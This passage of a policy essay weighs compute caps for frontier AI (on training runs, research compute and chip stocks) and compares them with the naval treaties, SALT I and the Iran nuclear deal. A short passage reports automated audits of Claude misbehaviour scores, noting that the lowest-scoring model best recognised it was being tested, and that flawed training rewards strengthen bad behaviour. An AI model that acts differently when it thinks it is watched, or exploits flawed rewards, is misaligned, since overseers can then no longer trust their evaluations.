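Anthropic's disclosure also raises a problem for Plan A, the proposed deal under which developers would publish their AI research. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that publishing methods is safe only if inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in just under four months at full speed. Hiding one would be expensive, but Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 66 times that number. Another commenter replies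 that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more compute.

### When a limit covers only part of training

Pachocki published the figures to support a different kind of limit, based on loss. He proposed that developers adopt common loss limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers couldn't get around such a limit by finding better data or pretraining methods, because those lower the loss as well.

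Developers could get around a limit on pretraining loss through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, 0.904, and o3's is barely lower at 0.902. 机器之心 reports that the three models score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A ban on losses below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

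Kaplan expects that developers under a limit on loss would build smaller base models and train them with much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and if one has a badly designed reward, heavy training strengthens whatever bad behaviour that reward encourages.

Anthropic's automated audits offer some support. Across four Claude models given the same later training, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 with the weakest base model to 2.67 with the strongest. Kaplan regards the evidence as preliminary, partly because the model with the lowest score was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. A cap on research compute would avoid this shift, since reinforcement learning counts towards the cap.

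### Whether researchers can do without chips

Sceptics and supporters of caps can both cite Kaplan. Sceptics can say that methods now matter more than the size of a training run, and supporters can answer that developers find those methods by running experiments on chips. These claims can both be true, and the dispute is about how well more or better researchers could make up for fewer experiments.

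Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which Tadepalli uses, assumes that extra research labour can always make up for lost chips. Under this formula, the million-chip developer, left with a third of its research chips, would need about 2.5 times as much research labour to keep up its old pace. If every useful idea instead needs a fixed amount of testing, a third of the chips allows a third of the progress, and extra researchers add nothing.

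Recent experience counts against the second assumption. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without a shortage of compute holding it back. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage could still slow research later. Tadepalli objects that researchers also got more chips during the same period, which weakens the evidence.

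Competition would shift easily to finding better methods under a cap on the size of training runs, because developers could keep using all their other chips for that research. Anthropic seems to have done much the same without a cap. A deep cut in research compute would leave developers with fewer experiments and fewer AI agents to find a substitute for compute. Better ideas would still make up part of the loss, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that some of them would need very few chips.

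### What happens when a cap ends

Stored potential is the capability a developer could gain quickly if a limit ended, because chips or methods had improved in the meantime. Suppose a cap holds the million-chip developer's training runs at their present size for two years, while its holdings grow 2.5-fold a year, to 6.25 million chips, and its methods improve threefold a year. After two years, a run of the permitted size is equivalent to nine of today's runs. If the cap then ends, the developer can start a run 6.25 times as large, equivalent to about 56 of today's.

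Without the cap, the developer would have reached the same point gradually. The cap kept its models weaker for two years, but most of the growth it held back then comes in a single training run, leaving safety researchers little time to study each step. The jump could be even larger if some of the new methods only help in large runs.

Other caps store different amounts. For the same developer, with the same demand for chips and each cap lasting two years:

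| Cap | Chips owned at the end | What the developer can do when the cap ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs held at their present size | 6.25 million | Train a model with 6.25 times the compute |
| 150,000 chips for capability research | 6.25 million | Return to 45% of its chips, nearly 19 times as many as before |
| 15% of chips for capability research | 6.25 million | Return to 45% of its chips, three times as many as before |
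| Stock cap of 1 million chips | 1 million | Begin buying more chips |

By Greenblatt's formula, 19 times the research compute would make progress about 3.7 times as fast, even with no extra labour. Lifting a stock cap would produce a much smaller immediate speed-up, because developers would first have to find sites and power and wait for chipmakers to fill their orders. They may have saved money during the cap, and a dollar will buy more computation than before, but they would still need time to get data centres working.

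Stored potential also adds to race pressure while the cap is in force. Under a cap on training runs, every new data centre makes a breach more valuable. A developer that broke the cap after one year could train a model with 2.5 times the permitted compute, and one that broke it after two years could use 6.25 times. Developers would also keep buying chips to have the most when the cap ended. A use cap can therefore slow AI research while leaving the competition for chips and capital as fierce as before, whereas a stock cap restrains that competition directly.

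OpenAI's recent progress may be an example of potential building up even without a cap. Mowshowitz notes that, by Pachocki's figures, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing capacity grew. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026 and could then use the accumulated improvements and capacity within months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described the model of that time as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to have proved this account, but it would explain the sudden change in OpenAI's pretraining loss without any recent leap in the speed of research.

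A regulator could reduce the jump by lifting a cap in steps. If the permitted size of a training run rose by 10% a month, the developer in the example would need about 19 months to use all its chips. But someone would have to enforce the limit throughout that time, so a gradual lift would not be possible if the cap collapsed because one party broke it.

### Limiting research as well as compute

Supporters of caps can reply that governments should limit algorithmic research too. Barnett warns against reading his results as proof that nobody can manage algorithmic progress. He thinks caps need to be supplemented by other measures, such as laws. MIRI's draft agreement takes this approach and restricts research into AI algorithms. Larsen and Dean would instead count such research towards their cap, along with generating and filtering training data.

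Someone has to decide which work counts toward the cap. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower rule, so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and outsiders can keep using the models and studying what the models can do. But in doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capability research than leave capability research uncounted. Some safety research would therefore have to compete with capability research for the same limited compute.

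They also treat work that needs little computation as negligible. That makes sense for measuring how a company uses its chips, but a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took almost no computation. A company could discover methods like these under any cap on research compute and apply them in every permitted training run.

To stop that, a government would have to restrict the research itself. If eight H100s are enough for half of the innovations in the catalogue, the law would have to cover university departments and small companies as well as frontier developers. Inspectors would need to read code and judge what researchers were trying to do, which is much harder than counting chips. The public would also wait longer for the benefits of better AI, a delay that Barnett thinks is probably worth accepting for safer development.

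Restricting research also conflicts with making rivals publish it. Publishing gives developers less reason to race, but it also makes every new method available to anyone with a hidden cluster. Keeping research secret would stop methods from spreading, but each developer would then have to guess what its rivals had found.

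## When a resource can be treated like a weapon

Chips are much easier to count than research ideas, but governments can count many things that no arms treaty has ever limited. Suppose two rival countries each agreed to cap their population at 100 million and their national income at $5 trillion. The treaty would limit the army either country could raise, because armies need people and money, but hardly anyone would call it arms control.

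The treaty would mostly cut spending that has nothing to do with war. Suppose one country spends 3% of its income on its armed forces and meets the cap by cutting everything in proportion. For every dollar it takes from the forces, it also gives up about $32 of food, housing, schools and everything else. It could instead spare the forces and take the whole cut from civilians, which would make its people poorer without making its neighbours safer. The rivals would do better to limit their fleets and leave their incomes alone, since a country needs years to turn income into a fleet and others can see the ships under construction.

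An agreement treats a resource like a weapon when it limits how much each party may hold, whatever the party intends to do with it. A cap on the number of chips a developer may own would do this. Caps on training runs or on the share of compute used for research would not, because they limit how a developer uses its chips rather than how many it owns. Ignoring intentions makes inspection much easier, but the parties then have to set the limit as if each holder would put everything it has to the most dangerous use.

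### Six conditions

The failed treaty on population and income suggests when such a limit would make sense:

1. The resource converts into a decisive advantage. If it doesn't, rivals gain little by limiting it.
2. Observers can tell dangerous holdings from harmless ones, so that the parties can limit the dangerous ones alone.
3. Inspectors can count the units.
4. Few suppliers make the resource, so a party can't easily obtain more out of sight.
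5. Converting harmless holdings into dangerous ones takes long enough for others to notice.
6. The parties can bear the loss of civilian value.

A resource that does badly on one condition can still be treated like a weapon if it does well on another. When observers can't tell dangerous holdings from harmless ones, the parties can cap all of them, provided civilians can manage with less. When conversion is fast, the parties can set the cap so low that converting everything would do little harm, but that leaves civilians with even less.

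Population and income fail the conditions on telling holdings apart and on civilian value, and because of nuclear weapons they also meet the first condition less well than they used to. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. Today North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. A cap on national income would have limited military power far more in 1913 than it would now.

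### Why some dual-use technologies have treaties

Nearly every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have limited many of these technologies. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain this pattern with two properties they call distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are developed the same way, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly states can convert one into the other. The harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more closely an observer has to inspect the technology.

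Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. Inspecting such a technology reveals more than the inspectors need to know. An inspection to check that nobody is arming drones at a civilian factory might also expose trade secrets about the motors and show an enemy which factories to bomb in a war.

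Inspection must be intrusive when a technology's military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, but intrusive inspection is dangerous for the host when the technology has many uses. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these traits a "dead zone" for arms control.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with limited inspection or none, as with warships and aircraft |
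| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear technology | The dead zone, as with cyber weapons and, since 1970, spacecraft |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, which they counted as 29 cases because some changed category over time. They judge that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biological weapons led to a treaty, and that treaty has no system for checking compliance. They scored the cases themselves, so the totals deserve some caution. The technologies that changed category are better evidence, because the rivals stayed the same while the technology changed.

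In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight, so the Americans wanted to inspect both programs. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American intelligence could tell the two apart from a distance, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

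Satellites, by contrast, had narrow and obvious purposes at first, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about other military and civilian systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Bad relations alone can't explain the failures, since the same governments signed missile agreements in June 1979 and 1987.

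Nuclear technology shows that a treaty can work even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about tanks, aircraft or factories. In 1967, West Germany worried that inspectors would steal its nuclear industry's secrets, though it also saw that inspections would reassure the Soviets that it wasn't building a bomb.

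Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because an AI system's purpose lies in its code, and armies and companies will use similar systems for almost everything. They suggest that states could restrict how others use AI instead of what they possess, but admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That is a serious weakness if the worry is a lead that nobody can reverse.

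Inspecting chips, however, is different from inspecting AI systems. To check a cap on the number of chips a country holds, an inspector has to find and count them, but doesn't need to read any code or know what the chips are doing. The host country would still reveal where its data centres are and roughly how much computing capacity its armed forces have, but it could keep its models and methods secret. The main difficulty would then be the loss of civilian value rather than inspection, because a cap that applies regardless of use also restricts civilian customers.

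Vaynman and Volpe's cases don't show whether such a cap would work, because the two researchers exclude components such as microprocessors and the means of production. They note that no international agreement has limited any of these technologies. States also had little to gain from limiting most of them. A treaty on chips would therefore lack a direct precedent, which is less discouraging than a record of failed attempts.

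### Bargaining over power itself

A country that gives up warships or chips has less to bargain with next time. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models this problem as two states dividing territory. In each round, one state proposes a new division and the other accepts it or goes to war. A state's chance of winning the war depends on its share of the territory, and the winner keeps all of it permanently. The first state therefore asks for as much as the other will give up without fighting.

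Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share. The state making the proposals then gains, in each round,

c × (1 − δ)²,

where c is what a war would cost the other state and δ is how much a state values the next round compared with the present one. If δ = 0.9 and c is a fifth of what all the territory yields in a round, the state gains 0.2 percentage points a round. If territory had no effect on power, it would gain c × (1 − δ), or 2 points, at once and nothing afterwards. States give way in much smaller steps when they are bargaining over power, but the steps don't stop until one state has nothing left.

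Whether a division of territory lasts depends on how much an extra share improves a state's chance of victory. If each extra percentage point of territory adds only half a point to that chance, a state that makes the proposals and starts with 70% will gradually fall to 54% and stay there. If each point adds two points, a state that starts with 55% will have more than 75% after 27 rounds, enough to be certain of winning. Fearon calls the first situation defence dominance and the second offence dominance.

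A ratio of chips between two countries would face the same pressure whenever they renegotiated it, though his paper isn't about arms treaties. The ratio could last if a few more chips made little difference to who would prevail. If they made a large difference, the side slightly ahead could use its strength to demand a little more, and then use that gain to demand more. Scaling laws don't show which case applies, since they relate compute to a model's performance and not to a country's power over its rival.

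In the examples so far, neither state goes to war, because there is always some concession small enough to be worth making. There may be no such concession when even a small transfer brings a sudden jump in power, as it might if the territory is the far bank of a river or high ground overlooking the enemy. The stronger state would like to promise not to exploit the jump, but the other has no reason to believe it and may prefer to fight immediately. In Fearon's model, this leads to war only if one state already dislikes the present division enough to fight over it.

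Enriched uranium brings such a jump in power when a country has enough for its first bomb. Chips might bring one too, if Stafford and Trager are right that most of the gain in the AI race comes with the last breakthrough. A cap on each side's stock of chips, set well below the number needed for that breakthrough, could then solve part of Fearon's problem. Each side would give up some of the means of getting a future advantage, instead of promising not to use it, and the other side could check that it had done so.

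Chips also suit gradual bargaining better than warships do. Fearon's peaceful outcome requires a resource that the parties can divide finely, and a country can easily give up a hundredth of its chips but has to give up battleships whole.

### Five resources compared

| Condition | Battleship hulls in the 1920s | Enriched uranium | Steel | Money | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Yes: a stronger battle fleet could control the sea | Yes: enough of it makes a bomb | Weak: one input among many | Partly: it buys any kind of power, but slowly | Disputed |
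| Dangerous holdings look different | Yes: guns and armour show | Partly: plants look alike, but inspectors can measure enrichment | No | No | No: the same chip does research and serves customers |
| Countable units | Yes | Yes, with inspectors on site | Partly: mills know their output, but steel is in everything | Partly: accounts can mislabel spending | Mostly: capacity is measurable, but some chips are hidden |
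| Few suppliers | Yes: few yards could build them | Yes: few countries enrich uranium | No | No | Yes, for now |
| Slow conversion | Yes: building one took years | Partly: the larger the stock, the faster the last step | Yes: years from mill to warship | Partly: money moves in a day, but weapons take years | No: chips switch quickly, though research then takes time |
| Bearable civilian loss | Yes: almost none | Mostly: power stations need only low enrichment | No | No | Only if customers keep most of their service |

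Battleships meet all six conditions, and the naval powers limited them in 1922 without sending inspectors into each other's shipyards. Merchant ships had no large guns or heavy armour, and shipbuilders couldn't add them without ruining the ships for trade. Giving up battleships didn't reduce a country's capacity to carry cargo.

Steel shows why meeting one condition isn't enough. The world makes nearly two billion tonnes a year, about the weight of a large 1920s battleship every ten minutes. A steel cap tight enough to prevent one ship would close factories everywhere. A battleship also takes years to build, so rivals have plenty of time to notice it. Slow conversion is therefore an argument for limiting the finished weapon rather than the raw material.

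Limiting money would have the same problems as limiting steel, and money is easier to disguise. A narrower limit on military budgets or on companies' AI spending would harm civilians less, but somebody would have to decide which spending counts.

Uranium is the most useful comparison for chips because it also has a large civilian use. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while a bomb usually needs around 90%. An agreement can therefore restrict highly enriched uranium and let power stations keep their fuel. Chips have no equivalent of enrichment level, because training a dangerous model does not physically change them.

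Whether chips meet the first condition depends on who is competing. Among companies, more compute brings better models and more customers, though by some measures the lead is temporary. Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let one nuclear power take much territory from another. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Two governments that both believe chips will decide their future have a reason to limit them, even if Fearon is correct.

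A larger advantage also gives each party more reason to cheat. In their chapter of the collection, Vaynman and Volpe write that agreements on AI are possible only if a cheater could neither keep its advantage secret for long nor gain very much from it. Rivals would therefore find it easiest to agree on a resource that is important enough to limit, but not so important that a single breach could let one of them win outright.

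### The objection that chips are ordinary capital

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole comparison with weapons. They call it a "category error" to count and cap AI as if it were a missile. In their view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over it by building up an industrial base of chips, factories, energy and skilled people. Within a single day, one model could prepare a lawyer's brief, compose phishing emails and help to design a protein, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that none of the inputs is suitable for inspections or ceilings. (A footnote says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article and that the authors edited it.)

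The example of the legal brief is a strong argument against limits that depend on how chips are used. It is weaker against a cap on the stock of chips, which applies regardless of use. But the objection then becomes one of economic cost. If chips are capital like lathes or lorries, capping a country's chips is a small version of the treaty capping national income, which nobody would call arms control.

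A resource is more like a weapon when a larger share of it goes to the dangerous activity. The country in the opening example gave up $32 of other spending for each dollar it took from its armed forces. The developer with a million H100-equivalents uses 450,000 of them for capability research and 550,000 for everything else. If it cut all its activities in proportion, it would give up about 1.2 other chips for each research chip. By this measure, a frontier developer's chips are much closer to weapons than national income is, but still far from battleships, for which the figure is close to zero.

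The ratio would be much worse for a hospital or a bank that does no frontier research, and it will get worse for developers too if serving customers takes a growing share of their chips. It also holds only if the developer cuts research and customer service in proportion. A developer that wanted to keep racing would cut customer service before research, just as a government preparing for war would protect its army.

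Dodge and Hochberg also weaken their claim that ceilings can't work. They want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, including those already abroad and those accessed through the cloud. That requires tracking chips reasonably well, and Dodge and Hochberg admit that tracking is poor. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. These leaks are a problem for a treaty too, though a treaty could give inspectors access that an exporting country lacks.

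### Whether large clusters do better than chips in general

The best reply to Dodge and Hochberg is that frontier AI depends on large clusters of advanced chips, which are scarcer and easier to see than chips in general. Heim and colleagues rate the inputs to AI training on their four properties, and only compute scores high on all of them. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, but a chip that one party is using can't do another party's work at the same time.

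Large clusters are hard to hide. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server and the cooling, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts. Heim and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of any kind exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Builders have added many since, but each still needs a large site, permits and a great deal of power. By contrast, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored need about 22 kilowatts, less than one fast charger for electric cars.

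The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Vaynman and Volpe disagree in Kreps and colleagues' collection, arguing that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories. Their evidence is that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept developing competitive models despite American export controls. This is good evidence that models can spread to countries with fewer chips, but it reveals little about who can manufacture the chips. Heim and colleagues have the better case on that question. Even Dodge and Hochberg accept that the choke points are real, and estimate that they have a half-life of five to ten years.

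But concentration helps only the party that controls the suppliers. The United States and its allies can restrict what China buys, but China has no similar control over what American companies buy. It would have to rely on inspectors or its own intelligence to check American compliance with a cap, and American officials would have to let it see enough to do so.

Satellites can help both sides find buildings, but a government could put a cluster underground or inside a factory, and most data centres mix AI with other work. Finding a site also doesn't show which models its chips are running. Large clusters are therefore easier to treat like weapons than chips in general when it comes to counting and supply, but it is no easier to tell whether they are being used for research or to serve customers.

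Limiting only large clusters would spare universities and small companies that own a few chips, but it would still affect most civilians. People who use AI through the internet mostly rely on the same giant data centres that developers use for research, so a cap low enough to slow frontier research could also make everyday AI services slower or more expensive.

Governments made missiles easy to tell from space rockets by putting the missiles in silos, and engineers might be able to help them make research clusters look different from those that serve customers. Plan A's proposal to refit data centres so that they can only run existing models would do this. The parties could then cap the clusters that could still do research and let the refitted ones grow. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a similar separation for military AI, using special chips or isolated networks. No one has yet shown that such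 a refit would hold against a government determined to undo it. If engineers could reverse it in a week, the refitted chips would still be available for a breakout.

Large clusters may also stop being necessary. If training methods keep getting three times more efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today will need about 1,200 in four years. Those would draw around 1.7 megawatts, no more than many hospitals and factories use. The parties would have to keep lowering the size at which a cluster counts as large, and each reduction would give them more sites to find and more ordinary users to inspect.

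## What past limits on ships, missiles and enriched uranium did

Governments have capped arsenals before. The naval powers limited battleships in 1922, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers in 1972, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and its enriched uranium, which also has civilian uses. The parties mostly stayed within the limits while they lasted. It is harder to establish what they did with the effort they saved, and whether they would have held back without them.

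### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

By November 1921 the United States had begun fifteen new capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers). Japan had begun or ordered fourteen and Britain eight. In February 1922 all three signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy, which capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships. The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches, according to the text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

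| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Ceiling on replacements (tons) | Ceiling as a share of the American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 33% |

The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of almost all their other capital ships, about 70 existing or planned ships according to Wikipedia's *Washington Naval Treaty*. They had six months to make the ships useless for war and another year to finish scrapping them. With a few exceptions, nobody could begin a new capital ship for ten years. The navies scrapped their ships as agreed and finance ministers cut naval budgets, according to a 2010 U.S. Naval Institute article by the historian Roger Dingman.

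The navies then turned to cruisers. The treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build, and all five navies wanted ships of exactly that size. By the spring of 1926 Britain had built or begun nine, Japan eight, and France and Italy two each, while the United States had not yet begun any. Some of these ships were ordinary replacements for old ones, and shipyards that had lost their battleship orders needed work. But the cruisers also caused a serious quarrel between Britain and the United States. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits, and the US government then authorised fifteen heavy cruisers in addition to the eight it had already approved.

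The London treaty of 1930 closed the gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. The first article of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as it was formally titled, also committed the five powers not to begin replacement battleships between 1931 and 1936. Japan won nearly 70% of American strength in the smaller ships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese admirals thought this too little to win a war. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks after the approval, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died some months later. Opponents of the treaties gradually took over the navy.

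Japan ended the system openly. It announced that it would leave unless Britain and the United States accepted naval equality, and its delegates walked out of the second London conference in January 1936. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, so the limits held until the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began the first of its Yamato-class battleships, which at 70,000 tons were twice the old limit. Britain began five battleships in 1936 and 1937 but could not build as fast as it wanted. Its capacity to build warships had halved between 1929 and 1935, partly because of the economic slump and partly because the treaties had left its yards with too few orders.

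A long cap can therefore reduce a country's ability to race as well as its arsenal, and may affect some countries more than others. Japanese yards survived on state orders and subsidies while British ones closed. A cap on chips could likewise close some chip factories, which would slow any later race but favour whichever government had paid to keep its factories open.

The main lesson for compute is that a limit can reduce competition even if rivals switch to another weapon. Heavy cruisers were poor substitutes for battleships, and Dingman reports that historians generally agree the naval treaties reduced defence spending. A cap on compute could work the same way if better training methods replaced only part of the lost compute. But the comparison fails over time, because training methods keep improving, while the treaty held cruisers to 10,000 tons for as long as it lasted. The signatories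 planned to meet about eight years after it took effect to consider technical changes. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be about 6,600 times as efficient after eight years.

### Missile launchers after 1972

The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers. Neither country could start building new fixed launchers for long-range missiles on land, so the United States stayed at 1,054 and the Soviet Union at about 1,618, counting those it was still building. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. To reach those numbers, each had to retire an older launcher for every one it added.

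The agreement let both sides put better missiles in their existing silos and set no limit on warheads. American engineers had been testing a missile that carried several warheads and could send each to a different target, a design known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The number of warheads on America's land-based missiles roughly doubled, from about 1,100 in 1969 to 2,250 in 1975, according to Historical Statistics of the United States, while the number of launchers did not change.

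The Soviet Union followed in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, collect the Pentagon's published estimates for all long-range forces, including bombers:

| Date | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1976 | 8,900 | 3,500 |
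| Start of 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

Norris and Cochran think the true totals were higher, partly because the Pentagon left some of its bomber weapons out of the published figures. But both countries' totals clearly grew. In the nine years after the freeze, the American total rose by more than half and the Soviet total nearly tripled.

More warheads per missile also gave each side more reason to shoot first. Suppose both sides have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker can fire all 1,000 and destroy only 500 silos. If each carries three, it can attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. By the mid-1970s, American officials worried that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could destroy most of their own land-based force, according to an official U.S. Defense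 Department history.

In 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the US arms control agency, warned President Nixon's advisers that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how the White House and the Pentagon defeated officials who wanted to ban MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, saw an advantage in leaving MIRVs unlimited. He told senators in 1972 that the SALT I agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he believed America was ahead. He underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would catch up, and later said he wished he "had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

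SALT I probably did less to spur the arms race than Kieninger argues. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, and its warhead total rose by 1,700 in the year and a half before the signing. The freeze failed to stop a build-up that had already started. It may have made warheads more attractive by ruling out new silos, but the United States did not want more silos anyway.

A treaty signed on the same day limited defences against missiles. One purpose of MIRVs was to overwhelm such defences, so the treaty might have reduced the United States' need for them, but it kept deploying them. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) explains why changes in defence have an uncertain effect on the number of weapons. If a defence makes each weapon 10% less effective, the other side may buy more weapons to do the same damage, or fewer because each is now worse value. Limiting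 defences makes each weapon more effective, which could likewise lead the other side to buy either fewer or more.

SALT I was meant to last only five years. An outline for its successor, agreed at Vladivostok in 1974, allowed each side 1,320 launchers with multiple warheads. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes the resulting SALT II treaty of 1979 as only a moderate limit on these launchers. The START treaty, which took effect in 1994, limited the warheads themselves and let each side inspect the other's bases. In March 2019, under its successor New START, the United States declared 1,365 deployed warheads and Russia 1,461, according to the U.S. government (2019). The Cold War had ended by then, so the treaties alone don't explain the reduction. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, and the treaty was due to expire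 in 2026.

SALT I limited the number of missile launchers, but the superpowers put new missiles in old silos. A cap on the number of AI chips would have a similar weakness, because developers could swap in faster ones. Even if the cap measured computing power in H100-equivalents, it would let developers get more capability out of each FLOP.

The later treaties fixed SALT's mistake by counting warheads, but AI negotiators may have no such remedy. A missile can lift only so much weight, which limits how many warheads it can carry, and inspectors can count the warheads. Nobody knows how much capability developers could eventually get from a FLOP, and there is no agreed unit for measuring capability.

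### Iran's uranium and centrifuges after 2015

Iran's nuclear deal is the nearest precedent for capping a stockpile with both civilian and military uses. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the country had broken its obligations. After years of sanctions and negotiations, Iran agreed in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

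The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped both its enriched uranium and the centrifuges it could use to make more. For fifteen years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, and could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. For ten years, Iran could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. Before the deal, it had about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly half of them running, and around ten tonnes of low-enriched material.

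Negotiators chose these numbers to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. That time is the enrichment work still to be done divided by the work the centrifuges can do in a year. Suppose a bomb takes 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, and one of the old centrifuges does 0.9 units of work a year. Producing the 28 kg takes about 5,400 units starting from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 starting from uranium already at 3.67%, because reaching 3.67% is nearly three quarters of the work. But starting from 3.67% also requires about 840 kg of that uranium, four times what the deal allowed.

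| Time to enrich one bomb's worth | About 10,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of 3.67% uranium | 2 months | 4 months |
| Only 203 kg of it | 6 months | 12 months |

By this rough estimate, neither cap alone would have gained a year. The figures exclude the time needed to build the bomb itself and assume Iran had no hidden centrifuges.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia and put about 13,000 centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring. The deal let Iran keep testing faster centrifuges on a small scale, which gave it better machines to install later. It also did not limit Iran's ballistic missiles. The Trump administration cited the lack of missile limits as one reason for leaving the deal in 2018, along with Iran's part in regional conflicts and nuclear limits it considered too weak.

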